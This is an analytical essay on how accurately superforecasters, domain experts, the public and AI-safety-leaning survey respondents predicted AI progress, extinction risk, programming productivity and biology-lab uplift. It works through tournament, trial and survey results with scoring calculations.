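Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead both groups to converge on good forecasts. The groups did not converge, with the experts putting the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the superforecasters at 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

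Hadshar reports that the spread of superforecasters' predicted dates for "advanced AI", defined as a system that passes four tests, shrank by 38% during the tournament. The spread among AI experts grew by 35%, but only nine of them answered, so one or two people could have caused the increase.

Some participants later blamed the format. The two groups had already been forecasting for months when they met, and they had to argue through optional written comments. This explanation is less convincing in light of a later project, in which 22 people with opposite views on AI risk spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and still hardly converged.

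### Accuracy on the first 38 questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the 38 questions that had resolved, which concerned bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The institute expressed differences in accuracy in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores typically vary between individuals.

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy |
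|---|---|
| Most accurate group of participants over the least accurate | 0.18 standard deviations |
| Median participant over the educated public | 1.82 standard deviations |
| Median forecast over individual forecasts | About 1 standard deviation |

The gap of 0.18 between the groups was not statistically significant. If individual scores follow a bell curve, a gap that size separates the 50th percentile from the 57th. The superforecasters and the experts forecasting in their own fields scored almost the same.

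Combining forecasts made far more difference to accuracy than choosing which group to ask. A gain of one standard deviation, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 84th, is more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. The median of a dozen experts was probably a better choice than a single superforecaster, as was the median of a dozen superforecasters over a single expert.

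Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues". The institute found weak evidence that the groups' median forecasts beat "no change", but no evidence that they beat "the trend continues", which also outperformed Tetlock's political experts.

This result reflects less badly on the forecasters than it seems to, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Suppose 20 independent events each have a 3% chance of happening. A forecaster who predicts 3% every time has the probabilities exactly right, but there is a 54% chance that none of the events happens. If none does, a rule of always predicting 0% gets a perfect score and the forecaster doesn't. If even one event happened, the rule would get an infinitely bad log score. A tournament about catastrophes is bound to contain many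 questions like this, and the rule does better than it should when the tournament is scored after a few years without a catastrophe.

Scores on the AI benchmarks rose faster than either group expected, so "no change" would have been a poor forecast there. The overall result therefore doesn't show that simple rules beat people on AI.

### The public sample

The third group, educated members of the public, answered a survey instead of joining the tournament's teams. They were much less accurate. A score 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's would fall at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

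As with the public survey for ForecastBench, the comparison doesn't isolate skill, because the tournament's participants had months to do research, read their teammates' arguments and revise their answers. The public sample was also better educated than the population, so a representative sample might have been further behind.

The public's estimates of rare events also depended on the format of the survey question. When asked for the odds of human extinction, in a form such as "1 in 1,000", respondents gave answers about a million times lower than when asked for a percentage. Many apparently had no definite probability in mind and were influenced by the format. Practised forecasters are probably less sensitive to this, but the organisers hadn't tested them. Since the effect appeared on extinction questions, it is a better reason to distrust the public's estimates of extreme risks than to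 dismiss the accuracy result.

### Experts were closer on AI

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The institute singled out four results: AI systems' scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of reading comprehension on long passages), and their gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The first two columns of the table give the probability each group assigned to each result. The last two give the experts' advantage if each result counts as a yes-or-no event.

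| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' lead, Brier score | Experts' lead, log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.205 | 0.83 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 0.299 | 1.24 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.319 | 0.77 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.119 | 1.32 |

The Olympiad question has the smallest gap between the two groups under the Brier score and the largest under the log score. The superforecasters' Brier score is $(1-0.023)^2=0.955$ and the experts' is $(1-0.086)^2=0.835$. Both are close to 1, the worst possible score, so the experts seem only slightly less wrong. The log scores are 3.77 and 2.45, a gap of 1.32. This gap depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, and the experts' probability was 3.7 times the superforecasters'.

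Which rule is more useful depends on the decision. The two forecasts were equally bad for someone who would have ignored anything below 10%, but the difference between 2.3% and 8.6% would have been very expensive for an insurer setting a price.

The benchmark questions asked forecasters to predict a score rather than answer yes or no, so their percentages have to be read differently. They are presumably the chance each group gave to a score at least as high as the real one. If so, a well-calibrated group should average about 50% over many such questions. On these three, the experts averaged 30% and the superforecasters 12%. The experts' forecasts were somewhat too low overall, though they gave the QuALITY result 43.5%, which means it was close to their median forecast. A fuller comparison would use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

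The Olympiad result is fairly secure, since two companies reached it. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI announced its success just after the closing ceremony and Google DeepMind followed on the Monday. OpenAI said its model worked under the contestants' rules, in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions with no tools or internet access. A stricter reading of the question could still matter, because performing at gold-medal level isn't quite the same as entering the competition and winning a medal.

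### How much the lead is worth

In 2023, before the 2024 benchmark results were known, Steinhardt ranked the tournament's experts above its superforecasters. The final results support his ranking. Averaged over all four outcomes, the experts gave what happened a 24.6% chance, while the superforecasters gave it 9.7%.

Such figures may come from very few experts. Hadshar reports that between five and nine AI experts answered some of the tournament's long-run AI questions, compared with 27 to 34 superforecasters. If similarly few experts answered the benchmark questions, replacing two or three of them could have changed the experts' median forecasts a lot.

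The AI experts' median forecast on one long-run question changed a lot when more of them answered it. The question was whether world economic output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. Among the five AI experts who answered it in the tournament and also took part in a later survey, the median tournament forecast was 25%. In the survey, 23 AI experts answered the same question, and their median was 5%. The superforecasters' median hardly changed, from 2.75% with 34 people to 3% with 78. The number of experts may not be the only reason for the change, because the survey offered no reward for accuracy and people answered it alone. But the median of five forecasts is the middle person's answer, so it can change a lot depending on who takes part.

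All four AI outcomes also depended on improvements in language models, so they are closer to one or two independent surprises than to four. The institute found no significant difference in overall accuracy, but that doesn't settle whether the experts' lead on AI was luck.

### Why the groups were level overall

AI made up only four of the 38 questions, so a large advantage there could easily disappear in the overall average. The Brier scores in the table give the experts a total lead of 0.94 on the four AI questions. If the experts had been worse by 0.028 on each of the other 34, the two groups would have tied overall. This is only an illustration, since the institute used its own standardised scores.

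On two climate questions, the experts were in fact further off. The table gives the median forecasts for 2024.

| | Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

Both groups expected much more progress than there was. The experts' error on the cost of hydrogen was a third larger than the superforecasters'. On carbon capture, the superforecasters' median was 32 times too high and the experts' was 60 times too high.

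The "experts" in these two comparisons were different people. Domain experts on AI questions came from the 32 AI specialists, and those on climate questions came from the nine climate specialists. Overall parity therefore means that specialists answering questions in their own fields were, on average, about as accurate as the superforecasters. It doesn't show that AI experts and superforecasters forecast AI equally well.

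In both fields, the specialists expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts looked better for AI, which moved fast, than for hydrogen and carbon capture, which moved slowly. Perhaps the AI experts understood something about language models that the superforecasters missed. Or perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect more from it, and AI happened to be the field where progress was fast enough to match. There are too few outcomes to separate these explanations. A useful test would be whether the experts also expected slow progress on AI questions where progress turned out to be slow.

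### Short-term accuracy and long-term risk

The institute also wanted to know whether short-term accuracy could show whose long-term forecasts deserve more trust. It sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' median estimates of the risks by 2100. It also calculated the correlation between accuracy and each risk estimate. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

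Neither people who are worried about extinction nor people who aren't can therefore claim that the better forecasters agree with them. The tournament's short-term results don't make the superforecasters' 1% estimate more credible, because the more accurate participants didn't lean towards low estimates.

The study compared forecasters' short-term accuracy with their beliefs about 2100, which nobody can score yet, so it does not show that short-term skill is useless for long-term forecasting. Skilled forecasters might be better at both horizons and still disagree about extinction, if the evidence available in 2022 was too weak to settle it.

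The measurements were also noisy, which pushes any correlation towards zero. A standard formula for this is

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_a R_b},$$

where $R_a$ and $R_b$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning the share of the variation between people that reflects lasting differences and not chance. Suppose accuracy on 38 questions has a reliability of 0.25 and the risk estimates are perfectly reliable. A true correlation of 0.3 would then appear as 0.15, which is about the smallest that 169 people can distinguish from zero. With so many dropouts, the real threshold was probably higher.

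The risk estimates weren't perfectly reliable either. In the survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance of a year with more than 15% economic growth by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so at least some superforecasters gave inconsistent answers.

Another difficulty is that the two sides often agreed about the near future. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not particularly extreme short-range ones. When two people give similar forecasts for 2024, what happens that year can't show which of them is the better forecaster. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look harder for evidence that supports their own side when they don't expect to be proved wrong soon. The most worried participants also overestimated how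 high other people's long-range AI risk forecasts would be.

But the disagreement may be about things that short-term questions barely measure. In the later project with 22 people, the worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The organisers looked for questions with answers by 2030 that might narrow this gap. By the participants' own estimates, even the best would have narrowed it by only about one percentage point on average. The same groups put the risk of a broader set of bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years at 40% and 30%, so much of their dispute was about timing.

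The experts, who expected more AI progress, also expected more risk from AI, and they were right about the progress. This is some reason to take their view of AI capabilities more seriously. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, which also depends on how people use AI systems and whether people can control them.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. The experts' Brier score will be better by 0.152 (0.828 against 0.980) if he does, while the superforecasters' will be better by only 0.008 if he doesn't. The result will depend on Bostrom's judgement of what counts as artificial general intelligence, and only five AI experts answered the question.

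## Forecasts of study results in programming and biology

Researchers can score forecasts much sooner than 2030 by asking people to predict the result of an experiment already under way, since these experiments usually end within months. The forecasters can all read the same description of the experiment. The experimenters then measure the result, so nobody has to judge afterwards whether AI has reached a vaguely worded milestone.

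One experiment gives only a few results to score forecasts against, and each result has its own margin of error. A group can also do well on one experiment by luck, so the size and direction of each group's errors are more informative than the ranking of the groups.

### AI tools and experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran in early 2025 to measure how AI tools affect the speed of experienced programmers. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They listed their tasks in advance, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

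The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR also asked outside AI experts and economists to forecast the overall result. The AI experts were machine learning specialists from leading AI companies and universities, and the economists were mainly academics and PhD students.

| | Change in task time with AI | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economists | −39% | 58 |
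| 54 machine learning experts | −38% | 57 |
| 16 developers | −24% | 43 |
| Baseline of no effect | 0% | 19 |
| Measured result | +19% | |

All three groups expected AI to save time, but tasks took 19% longer with it. A forecast of no effect would have been much closer than any group's. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, and the groups rank the same in accuracy anywhere in that range, except that the economists' and machine learning experts' forecasts are too close to rank against each other.

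The experts' forecasts were in line with two earlier experiments that Becker and colleagues cite, which found speedups of 56% and 21% on artificial programming tasks, an average of 38.5%. METR's developers were doing real work on code they knew very well, which left less room for AI to help. The experts had a description of the projects and the experiment, but they don't seem to have allowed enough for this difference. METR didn't yet know the result when they made their forecasts, so they couldn't have learned it from METR.

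METR asked the experts for the ratio of the average time without AI to the average time with it, so an answer of 2 meant that AI would halve the time. Most could earn up to $50, according to the formula

$$\max\left(0,\ 50\left(1-(\text{result}-\text{forecast})^2\right)\right).$$

The measured ratio was about 0.84. An expert who answered 1.64, equivalent to a 39% time saving, would have earned about $18. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that this payment rule isn't proper, because the payment can't fall below zero. Once a forecast is wrong by more than 1, a larger error doesn't reduce the payment further, so an uncertain expert may do better by forecasting one likely result than by reporting the average she expects.

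They also note that a forecast of this ratio doesn't convert exactly into a forecast of time saved. Suppose an expert thinks AI is equally likely to halve the time or make no difference. Her expected ratio is 1.5, which converts to a saving of 33%, but she actually expects a saving of 25%. The developers estimated minutes. Part of the 14-point gap between them and the machine learning experts could therefore come from how the question was asked, though this can't explain why every group expected a saving.

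The size of the errors also depends on how METR calculated the slowdown. METR's figure of 19% adjusts for the fact that the tasks on which developers could use AI happened to be slightly harder. Without that adjustment, the ratio of average times gives a slowdown of 34%. The adjustment is sensible, but the experts had forecast a ratio of average times, and using the unadjusted figure would add 15 percentage points to every error in the table.

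The developers' time estimates had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. They could also tell where AI would be more useful, since it didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most. But they were wrong about its average effect, and even after the trial they estimated that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Perhaps this was because they did each task only once and couldn't compare their times with and without AI.

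### METR's follow-up with newer tools

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer AI tools. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new developers. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

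METR considers these figures unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he or she avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI probably helped most, so METR thinks the true time saving is likely to be larger. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged people from taking part.

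METR asked for forecasts of a trial with early-2025 tools, so the later result for returning developers doesn't make the original forecasts accurate. That result could suggest that the forecasters were right about AI tools but a year early, since the developers' forecast of 24% is fairly close to the returning developers' 18%. However, the interval around that 18% includes both no effect and the machine learning experts' 38%.

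### When AI would match expert virologists

Biosecurity experts and superforecasters underestimated AI's performance on a virology test. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The researchers asked when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting laboratory problems. The median respondent said after 2030. The researchers then had virologists take the test and found that AI had already reached that level.

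The model was OpenAI's o3, and the result dates from April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median forecast was therefore more than five years too late. TIME reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the test, while virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas.

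The respondents' risk forecasts suggest how unlikely they thought such an early result was. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team in a test in early 2026. If one person held both views and gave the early result a probability of $p$, then

$$0.3\%\ge p\times1.5\%,$$

so $p$ could be at most 20%. The two medians may come from different people, which makes this only a rough guide.

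The 46 specialists in this study were experts on the subject of the test, not on AI, so their error doesn't show that AI experts would have been wrong too. Twenty-seven had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in one of the two. As with GPT-4's MMLU score, anyone who had seen unpublished results would have had a large advantage.

The Forecasting Research Institute adds that AI had probably reached another milestone early, on long written answers about biological risks. Most experts expected AI to reach the study's milestones between 2030 and 2040. As with Alexander's check of the 2022 survey, no forecast could yet have proved too early, so these two misses can't show that the respondents were too cautious about every milestone.

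Still, other forecasters made a similar error. Epoch AI reports that respondents to a separate survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025, which it did.

### A laboratory trial with novices

A third set of forecasts concerned whether AI helps novices with practical laboratory work. The nonprofit Active Site randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models available in mid-2025. Participants had eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks, three of which Active Site treated as core. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that independent judges assessed the work and that the researchers registered their statistical analysis before learning who had used AI.

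Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what percentage of each study group would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the forecasts with the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* The table gives the median forecasts, with the difference between the two medians in the last column.

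| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| Virologists and biosecurity experts together | 20% | 40% | +20 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

The groups were nearly equal in size, and the results correspond to five people succeeding without AI and four with it. The difference was not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that AI made novices worse. But chance is unlikely to explain the forecasters' error, because if 16% of novices could succeed with AI, as the superforecasters expected, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be below 1%.

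The superforecasters came closest to both success rates, but much of their lead came from recognising how rarely novices would succeed without AI. They expected AI to double the success rate, as did the two expert groups combined. The virologists expected the rate to rise by only a third, so they were the least wrong about AI's proportional effect even though their forecasts of the success rates were the worst.

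The ranking is uncertain. The difference between superforecasters and experts was not statistically significant (p = 0.73 without AI and 0.24 with it). When Parry and colleagues redrew their sample at random many times, the three groups kept their order in more than 75% of the draws. This is fairly weak support for an order they call robust, since it could change in almost a quarter of the draws.

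Their scores on 12 questions with known answers are better evidence in the superforecasters' favor. Of the 15 most accurate people, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the chance of ten or more superforecasters in the top 15 would be about 2%. However, Parry and colleagues chose the cut-off of 15 after trying others, and they don't draw a firm conclusion from a single trial.

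The earlier experts had put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, and said it would rise to 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team. AI had done so by the time of this survey, but its 77 respondents also put the risk at 0.3%. The two samples differed, and the new definition of an outbreak also covered a trillion dollars of damage. Even so, the result is a reason to be careful with answers to "what if" questions, because people may react less to a development when it happens than they expect to when asked to imagine it.

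Three months later, 65 of them took a second survey after seeing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. They also forecast the success rate with AI if the trial were repeated with newer models. The median was 7% for 2026 and 11% for 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one participant in a trial of the same size. Nearly all the forecasts will be too low if the newer models help novices much more.

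### Test scores and practical help

The groups underestimated AI's test scores and overestimated how much it would help people at work. The underestimates fit the tournament's results on MATH and MMLU, where AI also did better than expected. High test scores may lead people to expect too much practical help from AI, because tests leave out things like the unwritten rules of a large software project or the physical skills needed in a laboratory.

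In another biology trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tests from about 5% to over 17%. AI helped on every test except one with long written answers, where it made no clear difference. A forecaster who had seen only these results could easily have expected a large benefit in Active Site's laboratory too.

The studies also differ in ways other than whether they measured test scores or practical help. The virology question asked for a date years ahead, while the two trials asked about the size of an effect within months, and different people answered each set of questions. Three studies are too few to show which difference matters most, but a consistent bias towards expecting fast progress would have looked like skill on the virology test and like poor judgement in both trials.

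The people closest to the work also weren't always the best forecasters. The developers were more accurate than outside experts about AI's effect on their own programming, but the virologists were the least accurate about how many novices would succeed in a laboratory. Perhaps people who have done a job for years find it hard to imagine how a beginner would manage. AI experts and superforecasters did not answer the same questions in any of the three studies, so the results can't show which group better predicts how much AI will help.

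## The 2025 AI forecasting survey and the effective altruism community

Nobody appears to have tested members of the effective altruism (EA) community directly against AI researchers at forecasting. The closest evidence on AI comes from a survey run by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Many of the survey's respondents held views typical of the AI safety community.

In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report on the survey they ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, which asked for forecasts about the end of 2025. After filtering, it had 421 respondents, who could skip any question. The organisers promoted it through X, AI Digest's newsletter and their own networks. Several well-known people in AI, including the forecasters Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, shared their answers, so some of their followers may have taken part.

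### Who answered

Epoch AI reports that 73% of respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and that 80% of those had five years or less. About 58% of all respondents therefore claimed up to five years' experience, 15% claimed more and 27% claimed none.

Half of the respondents to AI Digest's survey expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in December 2024, while AI Digest's survey was open, and they put the chance of it arriving by 2042 at 50%. AI Digest's definition covered only cognitive tasks, but a 12-year gap suggests that its respondents weren't typical researchers. Three-quarters of AI Digest's respondents gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

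Epoch AI describes this combination of traits as fairly common in the AI safety community, which overlaps with the effective altruism community. The survey's background questions covered timelines, risk and experience, but did not cover membership of any movement. Someone can worry about AI without being an effective altruist, and many effective altruists work on global health or animal welfare and may pay little attention to AI. The survey therefore can't show how well the average effective altruist forecasts.

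### Forecasts and results

The table gives the levels listed in the survey before OpenAI announced its o3 model, the median forecasts and the results. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and the last column shows how many of those ranges contained it.

| | Starting level | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
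| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
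| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code that the AI starts with and 1 is the score of an engineer's reference solution.

The median forecast was more accurate than a forecast of no change on everything except public concern, though no change is an easy baseline to beat for benchmarks. Epoch AI thinks respondents missed on Cybench partly because they didn't extend the existing trend and partly because many expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

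The respondents also had out-of-date information about Cybench. AI Digest told them the best score was 35%, but the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to the correct starting level gives 72%, which would have halved the error.

Some of the results are less exact than they look. The RE-Bench figure covers only five of the seven tasks. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecasts and the result refer to somewhat different tests. Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error.

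The ranges were close to calibrated overall, with about 77% containing the result against a target of 80%. The share was 81% for the benchmarks and 65% for revenue and public concern. This is much better than the covid-19 experts did, but only 35% to 39% of the people who answered each question gave a valid range, and they may have been the more careful ones. All the ranges for a question also share one result, so the 906 ranges amount to at most seven independent tests.

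### The effect of o3

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December, almost three weeks after the survey opened. The best reported score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to about 24%, already higher than the median forecast that earlier respondents had given for the end of 2025.

The median FrontierMath forecast before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median afterwards was about 10 points too high. The overall median of 40% was almost exactly right only because it fell between the two. If AI Digest had closed the survey in mid-December, FrontierMath would have been its worst benchmark forecast.

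AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives enough of the leaderboard to estimate how much respondents gained by answering late. Of the 413 people ranked, 138 had answered before the announcement and 275 after it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works at the project, came 41st overall and eighth among the early respondents, so seven early respondents (5%) and 33 late ones (12%) finished above him. The late respondents had clearly seen important news that the early ones hadn't, though the groups may also have differed in other ways.

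An early respondent could still do well. Cotra registered her forecasts on 13 December and finished third.

The o3 announcement may have misled some late respondents about SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI reported a score of 71.7%, but Binksmith and colleagues didn't count it because they understood it to be the best of five attempts at each problem. They accepted 62% as the record for December. Anyone who based their forecast on 71.7% started almost ten points above that record, which could help explain why the median forecast was too high.

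### Short and long timelines

People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. Across the five benchmarks, the group with shorter timelines had an average accuracy score of −0.014, and the group with longer timelines averaged 0.059, where higher is better. The difference was tiny compared with the range of individual scores on the leaderboard (about −6 to 2) and was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

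The benchmark forecasts were about right, and the respondents' median date was 2030. But those who expected a later date forecast the benchmarks just as well, so the accuracy of the forecasts is no reason to prefer 2030. AI Futures Project remarks that a naive reading of the results would put AI roughly on track for that date.

Epoch AI points out that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter. Its example is Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how well benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI. A year of benchmark results can't resolve that disagreement, just as short-term accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament didn't indicate who was right about 2100.

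### OpenAI's risk ratings

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models could be without safeguards. OpenAI rated four kinds of risk from low to critical.

| Risk | Increase | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
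| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | No result | |

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its risk rating system. It stopped rating persuasion and began to assess biological and chemical risks under a new definition. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that they would therefore not be able to resolve the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Epoch AI's later table lists the answer to that question as yes.

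The forecasts look good only if the question is excluded. Their average Brier score is 0.14 without it and 0.26 with it, which is slightly worse than always saying 50%.

Under OpenAI's old definition, a model earned a high rating if it could either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or help someone with basic training create a known one. Many respondents argued that the first was unlikely, and Epoch AI agrees. But it thinks they were wrong to doubt the second as well, because it believes OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model achieved it. A company's rating does not measure what novices can do, however, and in Active Site's laboratory trial, which used earlier models, novices did no better with AI than without it.

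### Revenue and public concern

The median respondent expected the three companies' annualised revenue to reach about half of what it did. Epoch AI considered whether people had misread the question and forecast total revenue for 2025 instead of annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12). Of the 33 who explained their answers, nine clearly meant annualised revenue, two clearly meant the full-year total and 22 were vague, so misreading probably wasn't the main cause of the low forecasts.

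Part of the error came from the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024. The true figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected 3.4-fold growth, and applying that to the correct figure gives $21.8 billion. The outdated number therefore accounts for about $5.8 billion of the $14.4 billion shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

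Even Cotra forecast only $17 billion. In a review of her forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she writes that she was somewhat too optimistic about most of the benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. The usual view is that people do the reverse, underestimating test scores and overestimating practical value, and the programming and laboratory trials fit that view. Both results can be true, because revenue is what customers pay for AI, which can differ from how much it helps them.

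Respondents expected public concern to more than quadruple, but it rose by roughly half. Those who gave the highest forecasts, above 5%, often expected job losses or safety fears to get much more attention. Epoch AI suspects that many others just picked a round number such as 1% or 2%.

### Carlini's readers

Researchers can sometimes detect overconfidence before they know any outcomes. In November 2024, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher in machine learning and computer security, posted about 30 questions on his website about AI in 2027 and 2030 (*You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini 2024). He asked readers for probabilities on half of the questions and, on the other half, for a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer.

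In one question, readers forecast what percentage of the other participants in a programming contest the best AI system would beat. In *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025), Carlini shows that at most half of the readers can be right, whatever the result. Suppose ten people answer, five with a range of 50% to 70% and five with a range of 80% to 95%. No result can fall inside more than five of the ranges, although all ten people claimed to be 90% sure.

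A single question isn't conclusive evidence of overconfidence. Even if every range had a 90% chance of containing the answer, at least half of the readers could still miss together on up to one question in five. But Carlini found overconfidence on all of his questions, which is very hard to explain by chance.

The method can't identify who is overconfident, because one of the two camps in the example might be right. It also misses overconfidence that everyone shares. If all ten people had answered 50% to 60%, they would pass the test and could still all be wrong. Carlini thinks overconfidence affects both people who expect AI to replace all workers soon and people who dismiss it as a fad.

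AI Digest's respondents gave much better ranges, but they forecast one year ahead, while Carlini's readers forecast two to five. Carlini's readers were also self-selected, and he compared their answers with one another, not with those of AI researchers or superforecasters.

### The missing comparison

AI Digest's survey had the dated questions but not the separate groups that Levermore asked for. It had no separate samples of established AI researchers, superforecasters or the public, so nobody can say whether its respondents forecast better than those groups would have. Metaculus put the same questions to its users in its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, but early in 2025 several questions had only three to five forecasters each.

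The survey data could still support a smaller test. Binksmith and colleagues planned to compare respondents with and without AI experience, and those who rated AI risk as high or low, but Epoch AI's analysis gives scores only for respondents with short and long timelines.

The best evidence on LessWrong, which shares many members with the EA community, comes from contests on general questions. In the contest covered by Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022* (2023), 508 people forecast 71 events, such as whether Russia would invade Ukraine, with at most five minutes of research on each. LessWrong users did not significantly outperform the other entrants. The median superforecaster beat 84% of the others. But the contest ran on Scott Alexander's blog, so LessWrong users were competing mostly against other readers with a strong interest in forecasting, not against the public.

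Alexander also scored published forecasts by Future Perfect, an effective altruism-inspired section of the news site Vox. They placed at the 17th percentile. He warned that this was a quick calculation he hadn't checked, and it covered only the questions that Future Perfect had answered.

Wildeford's record is evidence for the opposite view. He finished 20th in the 2022 contest, when he was co-head of Rethink Priorities, an effective altruist research organisation. He came 65th of about 3,300 in the version without outside help described in Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024), and 14th in AI Digest's survey. Finishing in the top 4% three times is unlikely to be luck. But he is also one of the best forecasters on Metaculus, so his results are weak evidence of how well an average EA member forecasts.

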